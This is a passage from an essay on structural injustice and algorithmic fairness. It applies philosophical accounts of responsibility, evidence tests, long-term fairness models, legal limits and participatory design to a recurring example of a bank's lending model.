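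The bank has the most direct power and earns the profit, so it should run the trial and change its prices if the results support it. But it also has an interest in keeping its current prices. The regulator gains nothing from the loans and can make rules for every bank at once, so no bank has to fear losing business to a less careful competitor. It could require all banks to report how their prices affect defaults. Borrowers have little power individually but the greatest interest in change. They could compare their rates, perhaps through a tenants' association, and press the bank and the regulator to act.

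These requests are sensible, but the model doesn't specify how much each person must do. Suppose the engineer's manager tells her to drop the matter, and she has children to support. Her power is a reason to persist despite her weak position in the company, which is a reason to stop. Young gives no way to weigh these grounds against each other. In a passage Browne quotes in Browne and McKeown's volume, Young says we should not try to divide and measure people's shares of responsibility. The engineer also takes part in other unjust processes when she buys clothes and rents a home. Young would have her give priority to widespread, long-lasting violations of basic rights, but that leaves many injustices unranked.

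The model doesn't identify the remedy either. If a campaign won equal interest rates of 8%, the bank would lose money on borrowers with low scores and would probably stop lending to them. Erck, in *Taking responsibility responsibly*, argues that people who take on this kind of responsibility must therefore give reasonable thought to competing explanations of the injustice's causes. Good intentions don't excuse them from this, because a plan based on the wrong cause can make things worse.

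The limiting principle is also open to doubt. A rich resident of the same city who has never borrowed and owns no bank shares might be able to fund a fairer lender easily. If she has no part in the process, Young's model gives her no responsibility to change it, while a tenant who borrowed $1,000 has some. Her ability to help seems to matter more than her lack of connection in deciding whether to ask her.

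### Firms that could act and don't

Young asks more of powerful participants but is reluctant to blame them. McKeown, in the same volume, objects that Young pays too little attention to how much freedom different people have to act otherwise. Sandy's landlord can evict her because the courts, the police and property law support him. Following the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg, McKeown calls such a group of supporters a "social alignment". Weaker people can try to persuade the supporters to withdraw their support, or form a group of their own, such as a union. They can also try to get what they need elsewhere, as tenants could if the state built enough homes.

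McKeown calls an injustice pure only if nobody could foresee or remedy it, avoidable if powerful agents could, and deliberate if they prolong it for their own benefit. She argues that homelessness is avoidable, relying on the sociologist Matthew Desmond's study of evictions in Milwaukee. In American housing courts, 90% of landlords have lawyers, compared with 10% of tenants. A legal aid programme for families in the South Bronx prevented eviction in 86% of cases between 2005 and 2008. Some of those families might have kept their homes anyway, but governments clearly have remedies to try. McKeown considers sweatshops a deliberate injustice because she thinks multinational clothing companies lobby and set weak standards to keep labour cheap.

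The injustice in the lending system looks pure at first, since nobody has noticed the extra defaults. If the bank runs a trial and finds the figures in the table, the injustice becomes avoidable, because the bank could charge 15% and still make money. Keeping the 25% rate for the extra $3,900 would probably still be avoidable on McKeown's account. She puts landlords in that class because they gain from high rents, not from homelessness itself. If the banks lobbied against a public lender so that borrowers had nowhere else to go, the injustice would be deliberate.

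Young would ask the bank to join others in reform, but McKeown would demand much more of it. She holds that agents who could relieve an injustice and don't, or who deliberately prolong it, are morally responsible for it. The bank could no longer excuse itself as one contributor among thousands. Refusing to run the trial wouldn't excuse it either, because McKeown judges powerful agents by what they could foresee. Lenders have long known that high prices can cause defaults, so this injustice may always have been avoidable. McKeown doubts that any injustices are purely structural, though she considers climate change a possible example.

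It is less clear what McKeown should say about the software company. If it insists on a trial, some banks may buy from a competitor. The company could still insist, but McKeown doesn't say how much a firm would have to give up before it is fair to say that it "could not" act. The regulator could remove most of that loss by requiring a trial from every supplier.

### Harm that nobody can trace

Browne defines structural injustice more narrowly, as injustice that nobody can trace to particular people or institutions. If someone can trace it, the liability model applies, even when the people concerned meant no harm.

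The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni has challenged this with an example adapted from Derek Parfit. A man is wired to a torture machine with 50 million switches, each of which also turns on the lights in somebody's house. No single switch makes a noticeable difference to his pain, but together they cause agony. Sangiovanni argues that people who know this and keep using their switches when they have reasonable alternatives are treating the man as an inferior. He thinks they are therefore at fault, and that participants in structural injustice can be at fault in the same way.

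Browne replies that the wires make this harm traceable and that rewiring the houses is an obvious remedy. One family's decision to rent a home is not so directly connected to another family's homelessness. The first family also has no reasonable alternative, since it can't opt out of the housing market. Her reply works for ordinary tenants, but the bank is more like someone with a switch, because it has an alternative and can find out the effects of its prices.

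Browne allows that people may learn to trace a harm that used to be untraceable, and that it can then become a matter of moral or legal liability. In her example, most people fifty years ago had no way of knowing that their habits were changing the climate. Once researchers had established the connection, moral expectations changed, and governments could turn some of them into law.

In the lending case, a trial would show that charging 25% instead of 15% causes four extra defaults per 100 loans. It would not identify which four of the 15 people who defaulted would otherwise have repaid. A legislature could therefore limit the rate, but a court would struggle to decide whom to compensate. The reasons the borrowers move so often, which include short leases and casual work, might remain untraceable. Browne thinks governments should address such causes without waiting to find someone at fault.

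Browne's *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* (2025) applies a distinction between liability and structural injustice to AI. The distinction is useful to regulators, who could otherwise spend years looking for a culprit while borrowers keep paying too much. Browne also notes that while technology can make harms easier to trace, handing decisions to neural networks may make them harder to trace. But whether a harm is traceable depends partly on what records a company keeps. If companies could avoid liability because their systems were opaque, they would have a reason not to keep records, so regulators should first require them to do so.

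### Resentment without a culprit

Bad outcomes are not always wrongs, and Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, objects that McKeown leaves unclear what makes an outcome a wrong. Estlund (2020), in *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, examines the problem through what he calls grievance attitudes, such as resentment and indignation, which are warranted only if there has been a wrong. A person who stubs a toe on a stone may be angry at it, but the anger is mistaken because the stone has not wronged anyone.

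In the 2024 published version of his article, he presents the problem as a dilemma. If injustice requires culprits, the concept excludes cases that many people regard as clear injustices, such as Sandy's if everyone in her story acted properly. If it doesn't, the concept covers Sandy's case, but we then need to explain why she may resent her situation and not merely regret it.

One might hope that some structures are wrong in themselves, whoever caused them. Estlund argues against this in four steps:

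1. Take any structural pattern, such as one in which strong people can rob weak people without fear of punishment.
2. Nature could in principle produce that pattern. In his example, a hurricane destroys a town's system of law enforcement and makes it impossible to replace for several years. The strong can now rob the weak, whether or not they do.
3. A condition that only a hurricane produced doesn't warrant resentment.
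4. So the pattern alone can't warrant resentment. If the same pattern does when society produces it, something about the social cause must explain why.

The argument doesn't assume that every wrong has a culprit. Defenders of the idea of structural injustice can offer another explanation, but Estlund doubts that Young has done so. Saying that people act wrongly when they fail to repair the structure doesn't help, because the condition has to be "unjust already" before they fail to repair it. Their failure therefore explains only a second wrong.

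He also suggests that someone is at fault in many of the apparent exceptions. People can be at fault for carelessness or for doing nothing, and some of those at fault may be dead. If a builder ignored safety rules decades ago and the building collapses today, its residents have suffered a wrong. Sandy's troubles might similarly be the fault of past legislators.

In *Rage Against the Machine*, Collins argues that there can be structural wrongs without culprits. She thinks Estlund misdescribes structures by treating them as patterns that society or nature might cause. For Collins, a social structure is an object made up of people in connected roles, as a statue is made of clay. It can survive when individuals leave and others take their places. A hurricane could make the same people poor as a lending system does, but a hurricane couldn't be made up of lenders and borrowers whose choices keep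 it going.

Philosophers have suggested that blame is a way to protest against a wrong, bring people's moral understanding closer together, or show commitment to a rule. Collins argues that anger at a structure can be warranted because it serves the same purposes, as long as we separate its target from its audience. The borrowers' target is the lending system, and their audience is the engineer, the managers and everyone else whose choices maintain it. Unlike anger at a hurricane, their anger has an audience that can respond on the system's behalf, much as a head of state can apologise for something the state did centuries ago.

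This account explains well why the borrowers' anger isn't pointless, but less convincingly why the system has wronged them. Anger might improve the moral understanding of the people who hear it even if it rested on a mistake, so Collins has to assume that anger is fitting whenever it serves the purpose of blame. She could instead rely on her more modest suggestion that a structure may deserve contempt or disapproval even if it can't deserve resentment, since its practices and ideas are somewhat like a person's character.

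Who is right matters little in the lending case, because the borrowers have reason to resent the bank once it knows that it could profitably prevent defaults by lowering the rate. Estlund's dilemma threatens only the cases that McKeown calls pure. Even in those cases, people could have strong reasons to help the victims, as they do after a hurricane, but the victims could not demand that help as redress for a wrong.

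### A duty that everyone shares

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's last book, thinks responsibility for the future soon turns into blame. If the bank's directors ought to help change the lending system and do nothing for ten years, they are guilty of failing to act. Young's reluctance to blame such people seems to leave them with a duty they can ignore indefinitely. Robert Goodin and Christian Barry also reject her view that responsibility for structural injustice is mainly about the future. In an example by Barry and Kate Macdonald, ten people push a rock downhill onto a car when five could have moved it. Nobody's push was necessary, but all ten are liable for the damage. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* applies a similar criticism to the Iraq war, arguing that Young's model plays down the American people's guilt for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing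 the war.

Young can partly answer this, because she meant her model to work alongside liability. If the bank hides its trial results, we can blame it in the ordinary way. Browne adds that the liability model already covers the people with the rock.

Browne argues against Nussbaum using the example of Rosa, who rents a home in London to be near her work and so adds slightly to the demand that pushes rents up. If Rosa is guilty whenever she fails to act on an injustice she contributes to, she may be guilty thousands of times over. Browne prefers the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman's idea of "imperfect" responsibility, under which Rosa has to do a reasonable amount but may choose which causes to work on. This is fair to Rosa, but it doesn't suit the bank, which can't make up for its interest rates by working on another cause. Nussbaum is right about agents that contribute heavily to an injustice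 and have a clear way to remedy it.

Young also had a practical reason to avoid blame, since it makes people defensive and divides those who need to cooperate. Hayward, in *Responsibility and ignorance*, is less hopeful that privileged people will cooperate once they understand their responsibilities. Writing about racial injustice in America, she argues that they often have motives to remain ignorant, and that disruptive politics is needed to interrupt that ignorance. By the same reasoning, borrowers who blocked the bank's entrance might achieve more than borrowers who sent it a report.

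In *What is My Role in Changing the System?*, Zheng (2018) tries to make the shared duty specific by attaching it to social roles, such as parent, employee or citizen. A role is a set of expectations that people enforce with rewards and penalties, from praise to dismissal. Zheng argues that unjust structures consist of people performing their roles. So the engineer can't excuse herself by saying that the bank would have bought another model if she had refused to build this one, because her work is part of the structure even if it makes no difference to the outcome.

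Roles also leave room for change, because no job description specifies everything. Each person has an idea of what performing their role well would mean, which Zheng calls a role-ideal, and people should use it to push the role's boundaries. The engineer might decide that a good engineer checks how a model affects the people it scores, and spend part of her week doing so. The product manager might see himself as working for borrowers as well as banks. If enough of their colleagues did the same, the company would come to expect it.

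Zheng's account also gives a way to hold people to their duty without treating them as criminals. The engineer's colleagues can criticise her for doing her job narrowly, as they would if she wrote careless code. This partly answers Nussbaum, because someone who does nothing now faces a penalty. Some effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their money and time, object that talk of structural injustice absolves individuals of everything except political duties. Lenczewska and Yuan use Zheng's model in a similar way to reply that the duty to change structures demands more of individuals than these critics think.

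The account's weakness is that other people also enforce the old expectations. Zheng draws on sociologists who compare society to a body that keeps its temperature constant, so that when one person departs from a role, others push back. A manager may replace the engineer with someone who asks fewer questions. The engineer is safer if her colleagues act with her, and safer still if a professional body or the law makes such checks part of the job.

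People also differ in how freely they took on their roles. Fraser (2020) argues in *Opting-In* that Zheng's model can justify the higher demands only on people who chose their role. The engineer, the product manager and the bank's directors applied for their jobs, whereas few of the borrowers chose irregular pay and a short lease.

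## What can designers change inside a system?

Together with their company and the banks, the engineer and the product manager in the lending case decide whether the model exists, what it predicts, which data it uses, what happens to someone with a low score, and what anyone checks afterwards. They can't lengthen anyone's lease or make casual work more regular.

### Whether to build, and what to predict

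A model that ranks people for something scarce can change who gets it, but not how much there is. If a city has 100 subsidised homes and 300 families who need one, even the fairest ranking leaves 200 families without one. The housing department might help more of them by spending the model's budget on repairing empty flats. The model's designers can point this out or turn down the job, but only the council can pay for more homes. The model may still be worth building if, for example, officials currently give the homes to their friends.

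Once a team decides to build a system, its most powerful choice is often the target variable, as the hospital study showed. The product manager chose to predict defaults at the interest rate each bank charged. He could instead predict each borrower's chance of default at several rates, but the banks would first have to run a trial to collect the data.

### Evidence that depends on injustice

Even accurate data can depend on injustice for its usefulness. *Evidence Without Injustice*, by Michele Loi, Marcello Di Bello and Nicolò Cangiotti, compares two systems that direct police patrols. One uses past crime records to predict where crime will happen. The other uses cameras, spread evenly across the city, to find crimes that are under way or have just happened. Both send more patrols to minority neighbourhoods, where violent crime is more common, so more innocent people there risk being stopped,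 searched or shot. Hellman's principle counts against both systems, and Lazar and Stone's doesn't distinguish between them either. Yet many people feel that the predictive system is less fair.

Loi and colleagues think this is because past records predict crime only while certain injustices continue. Under their counterfactual independence test, a designer first identifies the mechanism that makes a piece of evidence informative, then decides whether that mechanism is part of structural injustice. If it is, she imagines a similar world without it and checks whether the evidence would still be informative there.

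Suppose the chance of a robbery tonight is 6% in areas with a high crime record and 2% in other areas. Knowing the record helps a police commander predict robberies. In an imagined just city, which never had segregation or neglected neighbourhoods, the chance is 3% everywhere. The record wouldn't help predict robberies there, so it fails the test. Now suppose a camera system raises an alert on 90% of nights when an area has a robbery and on 1% of nights when it doesn't.

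| Area | Chance of a robbery | Chance after a camera alert |
|---|---|---|
| Actual city, high crime record | 6% | 85% |
| Actual city, low crime record | 2% | 65% |
| Just city, all areas | 3% | 74% |

An alert is highly informative in both cities, so the camera passes. But an officer in the actual city who combines the alert with the area's record will trust alerts more in high-record areas, which restores some of the record's influence. A designer could prevent this by showing officers the alert without the record, though this would reduce accuracy somewhat.

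Some predictions pass the test too. Thieves prefer busy stations because crowds are distracted, and they would still prefer them in a just city. A run of break-ins on one street is a good reason to expect another there. Past convictions are harder to classify. They may predict new crimes because people return to the same unjust conditions, or because the police watch some groups more closely. Loi and colleagues would consider them suspect in either case.

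### Punishing and helping

Evidence that fails the test can still be useful. Loi and colleagues ask for more caution when officials use it to punish or restrict people, but they count the failure as an extra reason to use it to support people. A city that used crime records to send in more patrols would add to the burdens of people already harmed by injustice. Using the same records to decide where to install street lights or pay for mediation between neighbours would reduce some of the damage.

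In their medical example, a hospital has too little of an expensive drug and looks for the patients who will benefit most. Type 2 diabetes makes the drug less effective. Injustice helps explain why the disease is more common in poor communities, but the disease would make the drug less effective in a just society too, so it passes the test. Unstable housing also predicts a poor result, because patients miss appointments or have nowhere to store the medicine. This fails the test, and the hospital should offer these patients transport or storage instead of refusing them the drug. The hospital can't help patients with diabetes in the same way.

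The test also applies to the lending model. Irregular pay would make it harder to repay on time in almost any society, but frequent moves might be a much weaker predictor of late repayment in a city where tenants had long leases. The bank uses both facts to charge borrowers more, which is closer to a penalty than to help. It could instead use them to offer repayment dates that follow a borrower's wages.

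Passing the test does not settle whether a use is acceptable. Cameras may invade privacy, and a blood alcohol test can lead to a driving ban or to treatment.

### Imagining the just city

The 3% in the example is only a guess, and it depends on which injustices the designer removes. If she removes segregation but leaves unequal schools, the chance of a robbery might be 4% in high-record areas and 2.5% elsewhere, and the record would keep some of its predictive value. Evidence can therefore depend on injustice to varying degrees, which a pass-or-fail test would not show.

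Computer scientists often test a model by asking whether its output would change if a person's race were different and everything else stayed the same. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object that nobody can change a person's race and hold the rest fixed, because in a racially stratified society race is bound up with where people live, which schools they attend and which jobs they can get.

Loi and colleagues reply that their test leaves race unchanged and removes unjust practices such as redlining, in which American lenders and officials marked Black neighbourhoods as bad risks. They think it would go too far to object that redlining also shaped everything else, because in a city without redlining, cameras would still record what was in front of them and witnesses would still remember what they saw. Designers need only reasonable confidence about the just city, as with any other question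 about what would have happened.

The reply is convincing about cameras, but it makes passing the test easier to establish than failing it. A designer needs little more than physics to know that a camera would work in a just city, but she needs a theory of what causes crime to know that crime records would be useless there. If she is unsure, and the police want the records to decide whom to stop, she should probably assume that the records fail the test, because the residents will be harmed if she wrongly passes them.

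### Measuring conditions as well as groups

A designer can't study the effects of poor schools or distant clinics without data on them, and datasets for research on fairness often have none. The Adult dataset, a standard benchmark, contains no addresses. Tang and colleagues want developers to measure "social determinants" as well as sensitive attributes such as race and sex. A social determinant is a condition that everyone in some setting shares and that social forces largely shape. An average over the people in a setting qualifies only if nobody drew the setting's boundaries according to the characteristic being averaged. A zip code's school funding per pupil and its racial make-up both qualify, but the racial make-up of a district on an old redlining map does not, because officials drew those boundaries by race.

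The formal argument concerns a selective college that reserves places for minority applicants. In the model, applicants come from a rich or a poor region, and minority applicants are more likely to come from the poor one. Only region affects how well prepared applicants are. The quota helps minority applicants from both regions, but majority applicants from the poor region must compete with better-prepared applicants for the remaining places.

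Suppose the college has 60 places. There are 100 minority applicants, 80 from the poor region and 20 from the rich one, and 300 majority applicants, 100 from the poor region and 200 from the rich one. Scores in the rich region are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Applicants from the poor region are half as likely as those from the rich region to reach any given high score. The college reserves a quarter of its places, 15, for minority applicants, which matches their share of all applicants.

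| | Cut-off for minority applicants | Cut-off for majority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal regions | 75 | 82 |
| Equal regions | 85 | 85 |

When the regions are unequal, a majority applicant from the poor region needs 82 points, while a minority applicant who had every advantage of the rich region needs only 75. The college could avoid this by also considering where applicants went to school.

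Tang and colleagues draw a further conclusion, which they call a paradox: a quota is less likely to have this effect when the regions are very unequal, and more likely as conditions improve. They prove that the effect occurs unless

largest value of (share of rich region above a score ÷ share of poor region above it) ≥ minority admission rate ÷ majority admission rate

Greater inequality between the regions makes this condition easier to meet, but meeting it isn't enough to prevent the effect. With the unequal regions above, the condition holds (the left side is 2 and the right side is 1), yet the cut-offs differ by seven points. With equal regions, the difference disappears. The theorem therefore supports the warning about poor majority applicants but not the paradox.

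Comparing people only by race and sex can miss large differences within each group. In California, the median income of Black women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. This gap is partly built in, because the deprivation index includes income. Records of about 45,000 patients from an American hospital network are better evidence. White women in poor areas had their first breast screening on average more than three years later than white women in rich areas, although the same guidelines applied everywhere.

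Tang and colleagues then simulated 10,000 screenings in a poor area. About 1,367 of the women had their first screening before or at the onset of cancer if they came at the ages usual in poor areas, compared with about 1,461 if they came at the ages usual in rich areas. The simulation does not identify what delays the women, and Tang and colleagues make no causal claim. A designer could use such results to show a hospital in which areas women come late, but the hospital or the bus company would have to make it easier for them to come.

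An ordinary causal model treats these conditions as effects of race, but a school board cannot work out what to do from an arrow that runs from race to education. A model that includes school funding can help the board estimate what more money would achieve. Such models require data about where people live, which can expose residents to surveillance or a new form of redlining. Tang and colleagues propose keeping exact addresses in restricted storage and giving developers only measures of the area.

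### Connections between people

Suppose a professional networking site suggests contacts who share acquaintances with the user. Amara is one of 20 Black engineers in a city with 400 engineers, and most of her contacts are also Black. The site keeps suggesting people from the same small circle to her, while suggesting managers at ten firms to a white colleague. Both accept most of their suggestions, so the system is equally accurate for both.

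Ferrara attributes this kind of inequality to how an algorithm interacts with an existing network. People tend to connect with others like themselves, and those who already have many contacts gain new ones faster. In a 2022 study included in his thesis, he and his colleagues showed that recommendations based on existing connections can strengthen both tendencies, making popular people more central and minorities more isolated. A designer can counter this by suggesting some contacts from other parts of the network. The site could then introduce Amara to more managers, but it couldn't ensure that any of them hired her.

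Navigation apps can affect shops in a similar way. An app that always chooses the shortest route often sends everyone past the same businesses. Ferrara and his colleagues designed a method that sends more people past the least visited places by also using slightly longer routes, as long as these keep bringing the traveller closer to the destination. This adds a little time to drivers' trips, so the company should tell them.

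### How a fair rule can harm a group

A lender's decisions also change the people it will assess next year. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank that lends to two groups with different credit scores. Borrowers who repay gain points and those who default lose them. The average effect of a loan on someone with score x is

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

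where ρ(x) is the chance of repayment, c₊ is the gain after repayment, and c₋ is the loss after default, a negative number. The bank's expected profit has the same form, with money in place of points.

Suppose a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, and the bank earns $100 on a good loan and loses $400 on a bad one.

| Chance of repayment | Bank's expected result | Average change in score |
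|---|---|---|
| 90% | $50 gain | +52.5 |
| 70% | $50 loss | +7.5 |
| 50% | $150 loss | −37.5 |

A loan to someone with a 70% chance of repaying helps the borrower but costs the bank money. At 50%, it hurts both. Suppose the disadvantaged group has 100 members, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The other group has 1,000 members, and 800 of them have a 90% chance. With no requirement to equalize approval rates, the bank approves only the people with a 90% chance, 20 in the smaller group and 800 in the larger. If a rule requires equal rates, the bank does best by still approving 80% of the larger group, so it must also approve 80 people in the smaller one.

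| Approved in the smaller group | Bank's result on that group | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1,000 gain | +10.5 |
| 40 | $0 | +12 |
| 80 | $6,000 loss | −3 |

Liu and colleagues studied two rules meant to make lending fairer to a disadvantaged group. One requires equal approval rates across groups, and the other requires equal approval rates among people in each group who would repay. They proved that either rule can raise the disadvantaged group's average credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and that neither rule is always better. The second can even make a bank lend less to that group than it would without any rule. Both are more likely to help if the bank has been underestimating the group.

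One proposal is for a bank to aim directly for the best result for the disadvantaged group instead, while limiting how much profit it loses. In the example, the bank would approve 40 people and give up $1,000. It would need a good estimate of how loans affect borrowers, which few banks have.

They also proved that a bank concerned only with profit never lowers a group's average score, provided that every loan it profits from also helps the borrower on average. This assumption fits cautious banks better than payday lenders. A lender that charges 100% interest can profit from people who repay only 60% of the time, but those borrowers' scores would fall by 15 points on average. The model also treats the chance of repayment as fixed, so it leaves out the defaults that high interest rates cause.

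### Later results on long-term effects

More recent research gives more reason for hope about fairness over several rounds of decisions. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) call a policy fair if it leaves the average scores of two groups close together. They proved that a lender with one round may have to give up almost all its profit to do this, even when the groups are nearly identical at the start. But over many rounds, simple policies can remove the gap at low cost. The lender invests in people like the borrowers with a 70% chance of repaying, who lose it money now but are likely to improve.

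The lender recovers its investment only if these borrowers come back. A borrower with a better score can go to a competitor, so each bank has a reason to wait for others to lend first. A public lender, or a regulator that required every bank to take part, could solve this problem, but the designer of one bank's model can't.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studied when a fairer policy is also better for the lender. Lending to an applicant just below the cut-off costs the lender very little now, and if she repays, she returns as a safer customer. The paper simulated 500,000 applicants using American data on the credit scores of white and Black consumers. In one version of the simulation, repaying raised a score by 75 points, defaulting lowered it by 150 and being refused lowered it by 50. A lender that cared only about its immediate losses required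 a score of about 655 from Black applicants. Lowering this to about 580, without changing the cut-off for white applicants, reduced its losses in the next round.

This worked for a "Rawlsian" rule, which is meant to reduce the worse-off group's refusal rate and never lowers anyone else's approval rate. When the lender instead tried to equalise the two groups' refusal rates, it also refused more white applicants, and lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) likewise found that one form of short-term fairness need not conflict with long-term fairness.

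These results show that Liu and colleagues' warning doesn't apply to every fairness rule. But they come from models with a single score, in which researchers decide how much a loan helps or hurts. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that the scores and repayment records may reflect structural inequality.

### What to monitor after release

After release, a system's accuracy can improve because people's lives have become worse. Valdrighi and colleagues tested an extreme case in which scores fell by 150 points after a default and could never rise. As the lender approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, their average chance of repaying fell. The model nevertheless became more accurate, because many of the people it had wrongly approved now had such low scores that it correctly refused them. An engineer who tracked only accuracy would report this as progress, so she should also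 track borrowers' scores, and preferably their debts and housing.

Police records partly reflect where officers patrol, so they need an outside check, such as a survey of victims, which depends much less on patrols. Otherwise, the extra crime recorded in heavily patrolled areas will seem to justify the patrols.

American auditors often use the "four-fifths rule", which treats a group's selection rate as suspicious if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule ignores group size, so it can mislead auditors in either direction. Suppose the highest group's loan approval rate is 50%. A group with three approvals out of ten applicants would fail the rule, but if its true approval rate were 50%, three or fewer approvals would still occur about 17% of the time. A group of 1,000 with a 46% approval rate would pass, although a rate that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.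 Ferrara and his colleagues therefore propose tests that adjust for group size and indicate when there is too little data to decide.

Another proposal is to examine the reasons behind a system's decisions. Designers train a second model to guess a person's group from how much each fact contributed to that person's result. If it guesses better than chance, the system is treating the groups differently, even if it approves equal shares of both. An auditor still has to decide whether the difference is unjust. Casual workers, for instance, will get different reasons from salaried workers simply because their pay varies more.

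Tang and colleagues propose comparing results across areas with different levels of deprivation, and repeating the comparison as conditions change. If the engineer did this, she might find that loans were pushing tenants in one district into debt. To respond, her company would need a contract that let it change or withdraw the model, or a bank willing to act on the finding.

### What the law permits

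Several of these remedies treat groups differently, which American law restricts. Since 1991, federal law has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on the same grounds, and Liu and colleagues and Valdrighi and colleagues both warn that the separate cut-offs in their models may face legal obstacles. Except for mortgages and a few other cases, lenders usually may not ask an applicant's race, so they often have to estimate it when they test for bias. The Supreme Court rejected racial quotas in university admissions in 1978 and most other uses of race there in 2023, so an American college couldn't adopt the quota in Tang and colleagues' model.

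Designers have more legal freedom before they put a system into use. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court accepted that employers may consider, while designing a test, how to give people of every race a fair opportunity. But it did not let a city discard the results of a finished test because too few Black candidates had done well. By this reasoning, a hospital that chooses a better target variable for all its patients takes less legal risk than one that uses a different cut-off for each race.

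Using neighbourhood measures also carries legal risk. In July 2025 the Justice Department warned organisations that receive federal money against using location or other neutral criteria as a substitute for race. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers who use AI in hiring to use zip codes as such a substitute. American employers may also be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes one group without a business need. Individuals can sue under this rule because it is part of the employment statute, but in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Designers may therefore feel less pressure to check whether their systems disproportionately exclude a group.

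The EU has made it easier for developers to test AI systems for bias using sensitive data, such as race and health, which it generally restricts. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The Act's new Article 4a lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The law firm DLA Piper explains that they may do so only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The same law delayed the duties on many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. Many developers can therefore look for bias before the AI Act requires them to.

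Permission to use group data does not include permission to favour a group. EU equality law allows some positive action, but the Court of Justice has limited it. In 1997 the court accepted a German rule that preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented, as long as employers still considered each candidate individually. In 2000 it rejected a Swedish rule that could favour a less qualified candidate. A hiring tool that automatically accepted lower scores from women would probably be unlawful. The product manager's trial of a lower interest rate should avoid this problem in both Europe and the United States, because it could be open to every borrower with a low score, whatever their race or sex.

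## Does involving affected communities shift power?

The product manager could run his trial of a lower interest rate without speaking to a single borrower, although Young would want borrowers to have particular influence over it. Many companies and public bodies now say they involve the people their AI systems affect, but they mean very different things by it. In the lending case, there are four degrees of involvement:

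1. Informing: the bank tells borrowers that a model sets their rates and explains how it works.
2. Consulting: the bank asks borrowers for their views, then decides alone.
3. Deciding jointly: borrowers and managers set the rates together, and neither side can change them without the other.
4. Control or refusal: borrowers run the lender themselves, or can stop it from using the model.

If borrowers object, a bank that only informs or consults them can carry on as before. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein made a similar point about cities that consulted residents on redevelopment. She ranked participation on a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation to citizen control, and called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

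More involvement isn't always better. A borrower who needs $1,000 by Friday may prefer a clear notice to a seat on a committee. But borrowers who want to change the rates, not just understand them, need at least a share in setting them.

### Included without a say

Participation has served very different purposes. According to *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), Scandinavian researchers in the 1970s and 1980s used it to give workers more control over their wages and tasks, and to help unions bargain over new technology. Large American companies also involved workers in designing office technology, but mainly to make better products at lower cost. An older and worse precedent is British colonial Africa, where officials in the 1920s ruled through local chiefs and so gave foreign rule an appearance of consent.

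Birhane and colleagues find a similar range in AI. Some projects use participation to improve an algorithm, others to improve the way people develop it, and a few to explore what is worth building. In one example of the first kind, a set of activities helps people document a dataset. The participants have fixed tasks, so they may make the dataset more accurate without discussing its purpose, even though a government could use the improved data to target refugees.

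*At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) describes a "paradox of participation" in international AI governance. Representatives of poorer countries take part but gain no more power to allocate resources, set the agenda or make decisions. For example, an international body might invite Kenya to comment on guidelines for data labelling after richer members have agreed that the guidelines won't mention pay. Kenya's delegate could improve every sentence of the guidelines without doing anything about Faith's pay.

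Png, who also co-wrote the decolonial critique of AI with Mohamed and Isaac, argues from earlier research and does not measure how often the paradox occurs. It is still a useful test because it directs attention to budgets and agendas, which a list of attendees does not show.

### What participants could change

Most research projects described as participatory consult people about details. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system.

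| What participants could do | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Shape the user interface | 80 |
| Help decide the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influence the model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out the use of AI | 0 |

The leaders of a typical project might ask Nadia how her loan app should word a refusal, but not whether it should read her contacts. Leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects, and only 18 projects involved the same people more than once.

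The zero in the last row is weaker evidence that participants lacked power than the other figures are. If participants had rejected AI, the researchers would have had no AI system to describe, and their paper would probably not have been in the sample. Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 of the researchers, who mostly wanted to give participants more power but cited deadlines, funding and managers' targets as obstacles. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and thought this was better than nothing.

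Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023), in *Power and Public Participation in AI*, applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research and also found that it mostly informed or consulted participants. They add that researchers' writing often makes it hard to tell how much power participants had.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 projects, of which 39 were community-led and only six were public consultations. These figures look more encouraging than Delgado and colleagues' earlier ones, but they don't show that practice has improved, because Mushkani included a project only if public documents described a way for participants to influence decisions. That rule would exclude many of the projects that Delgado and colleagues examined. Mushkani also searched mainly in English and German, and 71 of the projects came from the United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya.

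In Mushkani's collection, people took part in defining the problem in 85 projects, but in training the model in only 16 and in developing it in nine. This gap would matter little if they made the final decision on how to define the problem, since that definition often determines the target variable. The counts don't show whether they did.

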